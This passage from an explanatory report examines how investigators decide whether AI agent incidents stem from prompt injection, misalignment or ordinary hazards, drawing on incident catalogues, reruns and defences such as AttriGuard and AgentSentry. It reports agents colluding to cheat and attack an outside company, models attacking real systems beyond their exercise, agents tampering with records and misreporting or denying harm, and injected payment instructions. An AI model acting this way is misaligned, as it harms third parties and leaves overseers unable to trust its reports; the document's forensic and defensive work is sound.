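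Neither the developer nor a user had written the messages, so they were untrusted content. Many were requests or assignments, which METR thinks the agents "may have taken to be instructions". In some of them, agents persuaded others to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, and one of those agents reasoned that it should "obey collective". An investigator who opened only one transcript could find a message from someone with no authority, followed by an attack on an outside company, which would look like a clear case of prompt injection.

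The wider record suggests a different explanation. METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the labels closely. The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew they were exceeding their authority. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", and another wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

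No outsider directed the agents. The messages came from agents running on the same two models, and the agents had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. Blocking the messages would have made the attack much harder, since the agents did things together that they probably could not have done alone, but it would not have removed their willingness to cheat. Injection may describe how an assignment spread from one agent to the next, but the underlying cause was misalignment.

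An accurate record of one agent's context can still mislead, because the text that redirected the agent may have come from another agent. The investigator then has to find out what caused the second agent to write it, and keep tracing back until they reach either an outsider or a model that started the chain unprompted.

### An agent that wrote the suspicious text itself

OpenAI uses an AI monitor to check almost all the work of its internal coding agents for misbehaviour. In one session, an agent received hundreds of requests for the time, apparently from an automated script. The agent eventually began to produce text that looked like prompt injection, including orders to delete the user's login keys and to ignore the developer's instructions.

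OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to inject anyone. Some readers disagreed and suggested that the model was trying to make the requests stop. An OpenAI researcher replied that deleting login keys would be unlikely to stop the requests, and that the text resembled examples from training against injection. Nobody has settled the question, but none of these explanations involves an attacker writing the text.

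A search of the log for suspicious phrases would have found this text and might have led someone to report an attack. But the agent wrote the text itself, and an injection has to be in the context before the action it is supposed to explain. In a longer session, it can be harder to tell the agent's output from an injection, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its later context. If the agent had saved the text in a file and a second agent had obeyed it, the second agent would have been injected, with no outsider involved.

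### When "it was injected" is an excuse

These cases give some reason to doubt injection as an explanation. An operator whose agent has deleted a customer's database would rather have been attacked than have designed the system badly, and a company that makes models would rather report a malicious email than a model that can't be trusted. A candidate injection is also easy to find, because an agent that has worked for hours has read thousands of lines written by strangers, and some of them will probably somewhat resemble what it did.

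Even a true claim of injection can hide poor design. If a stranger's ticket caused an agent to delete a production database, the ticket explains why the agent tried, but not why an agent that reads public tickets had permission to delete the database, or why nobody had to approve it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the outside attacker as the proximate cause of an injected agent's actions while the operator's account remains responsible for the session. This seems right to me, especially since the NCSC and others have publicly warned operators to plan for injection.

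Using injection as an excuse is more dangerous when the model is misaligned. If OpenAI had blamed the Hugging Face attack on the messages, it might have closed the message board and kept using the model. Training a model to ignore one kind of message can leave it just as willing to cheat when it faces an impossible task.

The more convenient it is to claim that an agent was injected, the more evidence the claim should require. Whoever makes the claim should be able to produce the injected text and show who could have put it where the agent found it. They should also be able to show from the log that the text entered the context before the action. The action should match the text in some detail that the user's request and the agent's ordinary work would not supply, such as an account number that appears nowhere else. An admission by the agent is not enough, because the Cincinnati agent gave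 two different accounts of the same incident.

This evidence could still be a coincidence. The Cincinnati thread came before the installation and contained matching commands, but the agent might have installed the tool without it. Investigators can check with a matched rerun, in which they run the agent again with and without the suspected text and keep everything else the same. If the agent deletes the database in half of the runs with the ticket and in none without it, as happened with the shared database in the Replit test, the case for injection is strong. If it deletes the database about as often either way, the ticket probably made no difference.

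Concluding that there was an attacker requires further evidence, because an agent can follow text that its author meant for human readers or that another agent wrote. If someone has deleted the email, or the operator didn't keep the tool results, investigators can report only that an injection was possible.

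## How often injection turns out to be the cause

Nobody knows what share of agents' unexplained actions comes from injection, because there is no complete record of them. The best available evidence is a few catalogues of public incidents. One of these, ROGUE-AI (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026), also tested the reported causes, including that of the Replit deletion. It attributed 41% of the incidents it analysed to injection, but only 3% of those that harmed someone outside a test.

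### What ROGUE-AI counted

AI agents searched the web in six rounds for events in which an agent had used a tool and caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They recorded 253 events that had become public between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent checked each record against the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own account of the failure. It confirmed 168 records, corrected 76, found that sources contradicted two, and could not confirm the other seven.

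Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were eligible for the analysis. The harm had to come from an action the agent chose, which ruled out failures of the vendor's own infrastructure. The researchers also excluded incidents in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and incidents they could not have rebuilt without training a model.

Two models from different companies chose a root cause for each incident, and a third settled their disagreements. If several causes fitted, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision. The most common, with 82 of the 199 incidents, was "untrusted instruction", meaning that the agent followed instructions in text from a source such as a web page, an email or a ticket. In 27 incidents the agent took a serious step without being required to confirm it, in another 27 it went beyond its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong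 database or payment amount. Malicious tools and packages accounted for 21. Some of those might also count as injection under a broader definition, because a tool's description can contain instructions, as in the WhatsApp attack.

The share of incidents caused by injection depends heavily on how the incidents became known. The figures in the third row are the total minus the first two rows.

| Kind of incident | Incidents | Prompt injection | Share |
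|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated attack on a shipped product | 89 | 76 | 85% |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Vendor evaluation or threat report | 38 | 4 | 11% |
| All eligible incidents | 199 | 82 | 41% |

Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 62 involved no attacker. In one, a user had told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant condensed its context, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. Another agent got the unit of a cryptocurrency payment wrong and sent about $441,000.

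### Why demonstrations and real harm differ

All but one of the 89 demonstrations involved an attacker, which is expected when researchers set out to show that an attack works.

A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), contains 487 records from 2022 onwards. Real harm occurred in only 2 of 199 cases where researchers or vendors disclosed a flaw and in 3 of 86 research demonstrations, compared with 87 of 92 failures without an attacker. A single research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted, which shows how concentrated this research can be. None of those 75 involved real harm.

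Ordinary hazards also come up more often than attacks. An agent with access to a production database can damage it in any session, whereas an injection works only if someone writes the text and gets it in front of the agent, and the agent obeys it. Many demonstrated attacks are published only after the vendor has fixed the product.

The two catalogues differ on how often attackers are involved. Someone suffered real harm in 81 of those 336 records, and Kumar and colleagues classed 44 of the 81 as attacks in the wild and 34 as failures without an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, attackers were involved in only 10 of 72. The finding that most real harm has no attacker therefore depends on the catalogue. Different rules about what to include probably explain much of the gap. The 44 are not a count of injections, because the registry's attacks can involve misuse, malicious components or conventional software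 flaws. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent security, warn that their counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

### Rerunning the incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of their incidents as 108 offline simulations and paired most of them with a version that lacked the reported cause. They ran five current models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the cause present (see the table) and in at most 1% without it.

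| Model | No attacker (48 simulations) | Untrusted instruction (43) | Malicious component (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did more harm without an attacker than with an untrusted instruction, although the difference for DeepSeek was one percentage point. This did not hold for every kind of attack. When a user asked an agent to install a malicious component, the agent usually followed the setup steps as the component's author intended. With all attacks combined, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one.

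Twelve of the simulations rebuilt published injection attacks on shipped products, including EchoLeak. These attacks caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. This low rate is weak evidence of resistance, because the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a log. Some simulations also lacked a detail of the original product, such as an interface that loads images in the agent's reply. After the researchers revised and reran eight of the attacks, each of the five models reproduced between zero and four of them. All of the attacks were already public, so this was a fixed test.

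The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so these percentages do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. All five models caused harm in 18 simulations, and none did in 51. When the researchers tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on ten of the destructive incidents, each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. In all six harmful sessions, the agent copied cloud files that were only empty placeholders and then deleted the originals.

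Of the 51 simulations that caused no harm at first, 39 produced the reported harm when they were revised or run with older or weaker models. That raised the share of simulations with the reported harm to 89%, the study's headline figure. Most of the reported accounts are therefore possible, but current models no longer make some of the mistakes.

The researchers also examined 208 harmful sessions, mostly from incidents without an attacker, by changing one thing just before the harmful step and letting the model choose again. Removing an attacker's text at least halved the harm in 13 sessions. Removing an outsider's text did so in 21 sessions that involved no attacker. Outside text can therefore contribute to an accident even if its author meant no harm, as may have happened in Cincinnati. More often, the agent had been asked to take the harmful step as part of its task (63 sessions) or had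 never seen the danger (53).

### Which defences reduced the harm

The researchers also ran about half of the simulations with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some, they wrote an adaptive variant in which the same harmful action took a different form. The table combines the results for the five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
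|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Checks on tools often failed against the variants because they matched the form of an action. One check blocked every path that a website had listed as off limits, so the variant put the data at an unlisted path. When a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool, approval tied to the tool's name let harm through in 15 of 16 sessions, while approval tied to a fingerprint of the description let harm through in none of 16.

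The perfect score for confirmation may overstate how well it protects real users. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, while a real one may click without reading or, as in the WhatsApp attack, see a box that hides the important part. GPT-5.6 Luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, but the other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without any defence.

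Injection filters have nothing to find in incidents without an attacker. In such incidents, a warning after each tool output helped if it named the danger and its consequence, for example that running the tests would wipe the production database. In simulations that nearly always ended in harm without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with one, and the other four models in up to 62%. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. Writing such a warning requires knowing about the danger beforehand, and the victims of these incidents generally did not.

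### Attempts on the live web

If injections rarely appear among the known causes of harm, this may be because few people attempt them. Researchers can look for attempts by searching public pages for text aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published the largest count by people with no security product to sell, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

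Most of these were not attempts to take over an agent. Site operators had written about 81% of them, often to spoil the output of programs that copy their pages or to forbid reuse of their content. With two smaller sources included, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, 13 of which tried to extract confidential information. The search relied on known phrases, so the count is a minimum. The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of the injections, and the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The models had no tools, so the test measured only whether an injection could change a summary.

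Google searched the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, and requests to keep AI away. There were few attempts at theft and little sophistication, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither search covered private email or, as Google points out, most social media, which are the entry points in several of the demonstrated attacks.

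Attacks on code repositories are rarer but better targeted. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half addressed an agent that the project itself ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. Nineteen targeted repositories of six prominent companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so maintainers there face a much higher rate than average. Both researchers work at the security vendor Radware, and one is also at a university. When they replayed the attacks offline, one small model carried out 19% of them. They did not establish how many had worked on the real targets.

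Security companies have also reported live attempts. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake software documentation site with hidden text that tells agents to pay a small licence fee. Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it on 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received real payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, and the site also tried to charge human visitors. No agent outside the test is confirmed to have paid.

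Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports that detections of longer malicious texts rose fivefold between March and May 2026. The rise could come from more attacks, more customers or a better detector. Neither the length of a text nor its detection shows that an agent obeyed it.

### What the catalogues miss

The true number of harmful injections is probably higher than two, but nobody knows by how much. Successful injections would be easy to miss, as data leaks can be. A company notices when its database is gone, but it may never notice that an agent copied a file to an outsider, because the original is still there and the agent's reply may not mention the copy. In ROGUE-AI, data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 cases, while data leaked in 10. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*,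 Zscaler's research director said the scam may have asked for small sums to avoid attention.

Accidents go unreported as well. In the ROGUE-AI reruns, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Researchers who find an attack also have more reason to publish it than owners have to report an accident they fixed by restoring a backup. More reports of either attacks or accidents would change the proportions.

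The labels are based on reports, few of which include what the agent had read before it acted, so "no attacker" may sometimes mean that nobody looked for one. A third model relabelled the 72 cases of harm in the wild without access to the first labels. Its labels matched the first ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 on the root cause. The group includes only two injections, so a few wrong labels could double or triple the count.

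Errors can also inflate counts of harm from injection. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, records Zscaler's discovery as an incident with financial losses, but Zscaler had shown payments only in its own sandbox. Anyone counting incidents from the monitor would include a case of real harm that nobody has established.

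### How much the starting point matters

Suppose the owner of the small firm finds that a stranger's email entered the assistant's context shortly before it forwarded the invoice, and that the email contained the same outside address. How sure should the owner be that this was an injection? It depends on how common injections are among comparable incidents and on how much better injection explains the evidence than the alternatives do:

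odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if injection was the cause ÷ probability of the evidence if it was not)

Suppose the evidence is 50 times more likely under injection, a number invented for this example. The number would be right if such a match appeared in half of all injections and in one of every 100 other incidents, but nobody has measured either figure. Based on ROGUE-AI's cases of harm in the wild, the odds of injection are 2 to 70 before the evidence and 100 to 70 after it, which is a probability of 100/170, or about 59%.

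| Incidents used as the starting point | Odds before | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 2 to 70 | 3% | 59% |
| All eligible incidents | 82 to 117 | 41% | 97% |
| Demonstrated attacks | 76 to 13 | 85% | Over 99% |

The same email leaves the owner with serious doubt in the first row and almost none in the second. Harm in the wild is the better starting point, because the firm has suffered real harm and no researcher was testing its assistant. The full catalogue contains so many injections largely because researchers looked for them.

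Even the first row is uncertain. If the 72 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of injections would run from about 0.8% to 9.6%, which would put the probability after the evidence between 28% and 84%. Many of the cases were also deletions, whereas the owner is looking at a leak. If both injections were among the ten leaks, the odds that injection caused a leak would start at 2 to 8, and the probability after the evidence would be about 93%.

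The factor for the evidence matters just as much, and investigators can easily overestimate it when they find suspicious text. Nakibly and Babo used two AI models in turn to pick out hidden attacks on GitHub, where attacks are very rare. After they removed text copied from templates, 1,019 items remained that the second model had labelled as attacks, and manual review confirmed 32. Many of the rest were false alarms, and about 100 were projects' instructions to their own agents.

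To be 95% sure that injection caused an incident, an owner who started from the rate among all eligible incidents would need evidence about 27 times as likely if injection was the cause as if it was not. If they started from the rate among incidents that caused harm in the wild, the evidence would have to be 665 times as likely.

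## How investigators test for an injected prompt

Investigators can test for an injected prompt by rerunning the agent with and without the suspicious email. This can give much stronger evidence than finding the email in a log, which is unlikely to be 665 times as probable under injection as under every other explanation. They can do the rerun only if they still have the email and the other records it requires. Before testing, they have to stop the agent, save the records, list what the agent had read and work out the possible causes.

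### Containing the agent and saving the records

After finding an unexplained invoice in the sent folder, the owner of the small firm should pause the assistant and withdraw its access to the mailbox, because the instruction may still be there for it to read again. Deleting the stranger's email, resetting the assistant's memory and installing the latest update could also make the firm safer, but these steps destroy evidence that investigators will need, so the owner should make copies first.

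*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it decays and advises investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence they can reach. The working memory of the chips that run the model may not outlast a single request, and investigators can rarely recover it afterwards. The context exactly as the model received it is the next most short-lived, and it usually disappears with the request unless the software logs it. Logs and saved notes last longer. The model's weights and training data last longest, but usually only the provider has them, so the firm that suffers the harm often cannot reach the evidence that would best explain it.

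The owner should ask the supplier for the full context at each step, including tool results, and for the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software. A copy of the sent folder would show what the assistant did but not what it had read. Investigators can record when they copied each file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Agents have tampered with records of their own actions, so the copies should be stored where the agent cannot change them.

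### Listing what the agent had read

Investigators then list all the untrusted content that entered the context before the action. For the email assistant, this means the stranger's message, the other eleven messages, tool descriptions, notes from earlier sessions and any summary of older text. If a note looks suspicious, they have to make the same list for the session in which the agent wrote it.

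An injection may not sound like a command, so working backwards from the action is often better than searching for suspicious phrases. For example, if an assistant sent a message to an outside address that first appears in a stranger's email, that email may well contain the injection. If the address was already in the owner's address book, the assistant may have just picked the wrong contact.

A quick search can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during security tests. It disclosed three incidents, then discovered in August that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents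 and no others as serious.

### System, contextual and cognitive causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted a method from fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They describe three kinds of cause. System factors are choices in the agent's training and design. Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are observable faults in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, makes decisions or carries them out. The term does not imply that an agent thinks as people do.

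The table applies the framework to the forwarded invoice.

| Kind of cause | Possible cause of the forwarded invoice | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The supplier's filter let the email through, or training left the model too ready to follow tool results | System prompt, logs from the surrounding software, design documents and change logs |
| Contextual | A stranger's email contained an instruction, and the assistant had permission to forward mail | The owner's request, the text the assistant read, details of its tools |
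| Cognitive | The assistant treated the stranger's instruction as the owner's | The model's reasoning, replies and tool calls |

The model's reasoning, replies and tool calls can also provide evidence about the other kinds of cause, as can timestamps.

All three rows can be true of the same incident. A successful injection needs a contextual cause, the stranger's text, and usually also a system that let the text through and a model that wrongly followed it. Finding a weak filter therefore does not rule out injection. Ezell and colleagues point out that different people can fix different causes. For example, the supplier can improve the filter while the owner blocks the sender.

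To choose between explanations, investigators need to work out what each one predicts. If the stranger's email caused the assistant to forward the invoice, the assistant should rarely do so without that email. If the assistant confused the outside address with a similar one in the address book, it should make the same mistake without the email, and stop making it when someone removes the similar entry. An overeager assistant might forward invoices whenever a message mentions a payment, even if nobody told it to. Misalignment is harder to test because it would show up as a pattern across many situations, so investigators would have to look beyond this mailbox.

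Even a well-documented attack can leave much of this undecided. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, using only public information. They could say that Copilot's software had stopped neither the malicious email nor the harmful output, but they did not know enough about its design to say why. They also could not tell which emails would have triggered the leak, nor whether the model had mistaken the hidden instruction for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences before and after Microsoft's patch.

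### The matched rerun

A log can show that an email arrived before an action, but not that the action depended on it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) criticise the common practice of having a person or a model read a finished transcript and name the cause. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should restore the agent to an earlier point, change only that thing and let the agent continue.

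Suppose investigators have a copy of the assistant's context and mailbox from just after it fetched the twelve messages. They connect it to dummy tools, so that nothing really leaves the firm, and run it from that point many times. Half of the runs include the stranger's email, and the other half have a harmless email in its place. The investigators decide beforehand what counts as harm, in this case any call that forwards an invoice to an outsider. They then estimate

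effect = Pr[harm | do(suspect text present)] − Pr[harm | do(suspect text replaced)]

Pr stands for probability, and do(…) means that the investigators set the condition themselves. They do this because mailboxes that happened to receive such an email might differ in other ways from mailboxes that did not. For example, a firm that publishes its address may get more unusual mail of every kind.

The text that replaces a suspect email should be neutral and of the same length. If investigators deleted a long email instead, they would also shorten the context, which can change an agent's behaviour by itself. The OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails did so after its context was condensed and it lost an instruction. A long, harmless email might cause the same problem, and investigators who only tested the agent with the email removed would wrongly blame the email's content.

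Investigators also have to choose where to restart. If the assistant read the email, saved a note about it and then forwarded the invoice, restarting after the note would preserve the attacker's influence even with the email removed. To measure the email's whole effect, they have to restart before the assistant reads it. If they don't know which step mattered, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers a method that has the model choose one step again and measures how the range of outcomes changes.

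To narrow down the cause further, investigators can replace the outside address in the email with a different invented one. If the assistant then forwards the invoice to the new address, the email is supplying the destination. Investigators can also keep the email's wording and change the label that marks its source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that placed the same wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in text from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The placement changed how often the model corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the assistant obeys the stranger's text only when the software labels it as the owner's, the main fault is in the software.

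Restoring an agent exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and followed a fixed list of actions, with no language model involved. Five copies of each state agreed with one another every time. But with a 20% failure rate, they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 states, because the saved files did not include the position of the random number generator. When the researchers saved that position too, all 24 matched. The final score was the same in every case, so an investigator who checked only the score would not have noticed the mismatch. Because restored copies can agree with one another and still differ from the original, investigators should first rerun the unedited history and check that it behaves like the original.

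### How many runs are enough

Because the model samples its actions, a single run of each version is weak evidence. Suppose investigators run the assistant 15 times with the stranger's email and 15 times with neutral text, and it forwards the invoice in seven of the runs with the email and none of the others. The email's estimated effect on the forwarding rate is 7/15 − 0/15, or about 47 percentage points.

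Fisher's exact test gives the chance of such a split if the email made no difference. There were seven harmful runs among the 30. If they were spread at random, the probability that all seven would fall in the group with the email is

C(15, 7) ÷ C(30, 7) = 6,435 ÷ 2,035,800 ≈ 0.003

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A result this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in 1,000, so the email almost certainly made a difference. The table gives the same calculation for weaker results.

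| Harmful runs with the email | Harmful runs with neutral text | Estimated effect | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 47 points | 0.003 |
| 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 27 points | 0.05 |
| 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 points | 0.24 |

If the email had no effect, two harmful runs against none would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The email could still be the cause, because an injection that works only occasionally would often produce such a result. If this one works 10% of the time and the assistant never forwards invoices otherwise, a test with 15 runs of each version has only about a 6% chance of reaching the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With 100 runs of each version, the chance is about 98%.

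Injections may well have low success rates against current models, so many real injections would probably fail to reproduce the forward in 15 runs.

Testing many suspect texts causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If investigators test 20 harmless texts separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. They can reduce this risk by first replacing all the outside text at once, then testing individual messages only if the harm disappears. They should confirm the result with fresh runs.

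A strong effect does not prove an attack, because the matched controls that Wang and colleagues used also picked out ordinary hazards. Investigators still have to find out who wrote the text and whether the owner authorised the agent to rely on it.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's assessment of its four incidents, published in September 2026, is an unusually detailed example of this kind of testing. The models had been doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Nobody had injected a prompt. The question was why the models had carried on despite signs that their surroundings were real.

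On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

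Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise the evidence that it was acting on a real system. It showed each tool result separately to fresh copies of the model, which classed 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly identified the result as such a sign.

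Anthropic then went back to two points in the transcript, edited the evidence and let the model continue. One point was just before the model committed to uploading the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before the edit. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main reason for those actions, evidence against it should have made them less common.

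One edit did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route. It was a line in the tool result stating that the target was a live computer on the public internet. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. The model's view of its surroundings therefore had some influence. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had recklessly continued with its task, and it now classes both as misalignment. The first explanation was more incomplete than false, since Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened without the open internet connection.

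The company also tested whether the model kept going because it had already started, by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. Without a reminder it never stopped. An investigator who inserts a warning at one point and sees the agent stop should therefore be careful about concluding that the warning would have prevented the incident.

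Another model had attacked an unrelated company's systems, recognised the company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was less reassuring than it looked. With a fictitious name in place of the real one, it never stopped. Anthropic also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning. A statement that the situation was real made it stop every time, while a neutral sentence made it stop in 14% of runs. The increase from 5.5% to 14% may be chance, but investigators need a neutral edit for comparison because inserting any sentence at all could cause some of the change.

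Investigators can test a suspected injection the same way, by editing the stranger's email instead of the signs of a real internet. The test has the same weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another model simulated the tool results, which may not have matched what real systems would have returned. Earlier harmful actions stayed in the transcript and may have made further ones more likely. Anthropic used AI graders to classify most of the results, and considers comparisons between versions more reliable than any single percentage. It found no single root cause in the models' training, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

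### What an agent's explanation is worth

The easiest test is to ask the agent. Anthropic also tried this, pausing the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

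An agent's explanation of its actions is even less reliable after an injection, because the attacker may have supplied the explanation along with the instruction. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) warns that a compromised model can produce a plausible justification for a malicious action. For instance, if an email describes a transfer as part of an audit, the agent might sincerely report that it was helping with an audit.

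The reasoning that a model writes as it works is more useful, but it has misled both investigators and software. Anthropic found that monitors designed to read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic still says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That level of trust seems too generous, since an explanation based on them had to be withdrawn. Written reasoning is a good source of hypotheses, which investigators can then test with a rerun.

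### Automatic attribution of tool calls

Some defences run a small version of the same test before each tool call. AttriGuard lets the agent propose a call, then queries the model again with a rewritten version of the outside text. The rewrite keeps the facts but weakens anything that might direct the agent. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, changes commands into reports of what the text contains, and removes reasons that make an action seem necessary. The agent's earlier actions stay the same so that the two runs do not diverge before this call. If the model does not propose an equivalent call the second time, AttriGuard blocks the original.

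The ideal quantity behind this is the control effect of the outside text on a call c:

control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call with the original text, and p₀(c) is its probability when the text supplies only information. A large difference suggests that the text is directing the agent. Commercial models generally do not expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the agent still makes the call with the information-only version.

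In tests of AttriGuard on four models, He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded, though the defence reduced ordinary performance by about 3% and doubled token use. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with at least 29.5% against the other defences tested. AttriGuard is not designed to catch attacks that need no tool call, so it would not detect the assistant leaving the bank's warning out of its summary.

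*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the comparison each time a tool returns something. The system compares up to four versions of the agent's next step. Two keep the user's request, and two replace it with a question about whether the outside text is meant to control the agent. In each pair, one version has the original outside text and the other has a copy without the suspicious passages. If the proposed action disappears when those passages are removed but the user's request is kept, the system flags a suspected injection. It also looks for gradual changes over several steps. After flagging an injection, it removes the passages and lets the agent continue, whereas simply blocking the agent might leave the user's task unfinished.

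Zhang and colleagues compared the two defences on three models. The attack success rates in the table are averages over three kinds of fixed attack. A false alarm is an intervention in a harmless task, of which there were 97.

| Model | Attack success without a defence | AttriGuard: attack success | AttriGuard: false alarms | AgentSentry: attack success | AgentSentry: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
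| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 4.2% | 25.8% | 0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% | 1.5% | 20.6% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 7.3% | 23.7% | 0% | 4.1% |

The researchers were testing their own system against a competitor, and none of these models is recent. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry also roughly doubled the time per task.

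AgentSentry did worse when the malicious text acted after a delay, passed through memory or was spread over several sources, and 11 of 96 such attacks succeeded. In a separate test of attacks designed to defeat it, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those still worked against AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for AgentSentry to remove.

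A larger problem is that these systems measure what influenced an action, while an investigator looking for an injection needs to know whether the action was authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look it up, so a tool result must influence the transfer, even though the user chose the recipient. The researchers built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed identical and only the source of one detail changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. In all 24, this made the action look more like an attack, according to a score modelled on another defence, CausalArmor. On average, the score moved further than when the researchers made the action unauthorised, for instance by sending the money to someone else.

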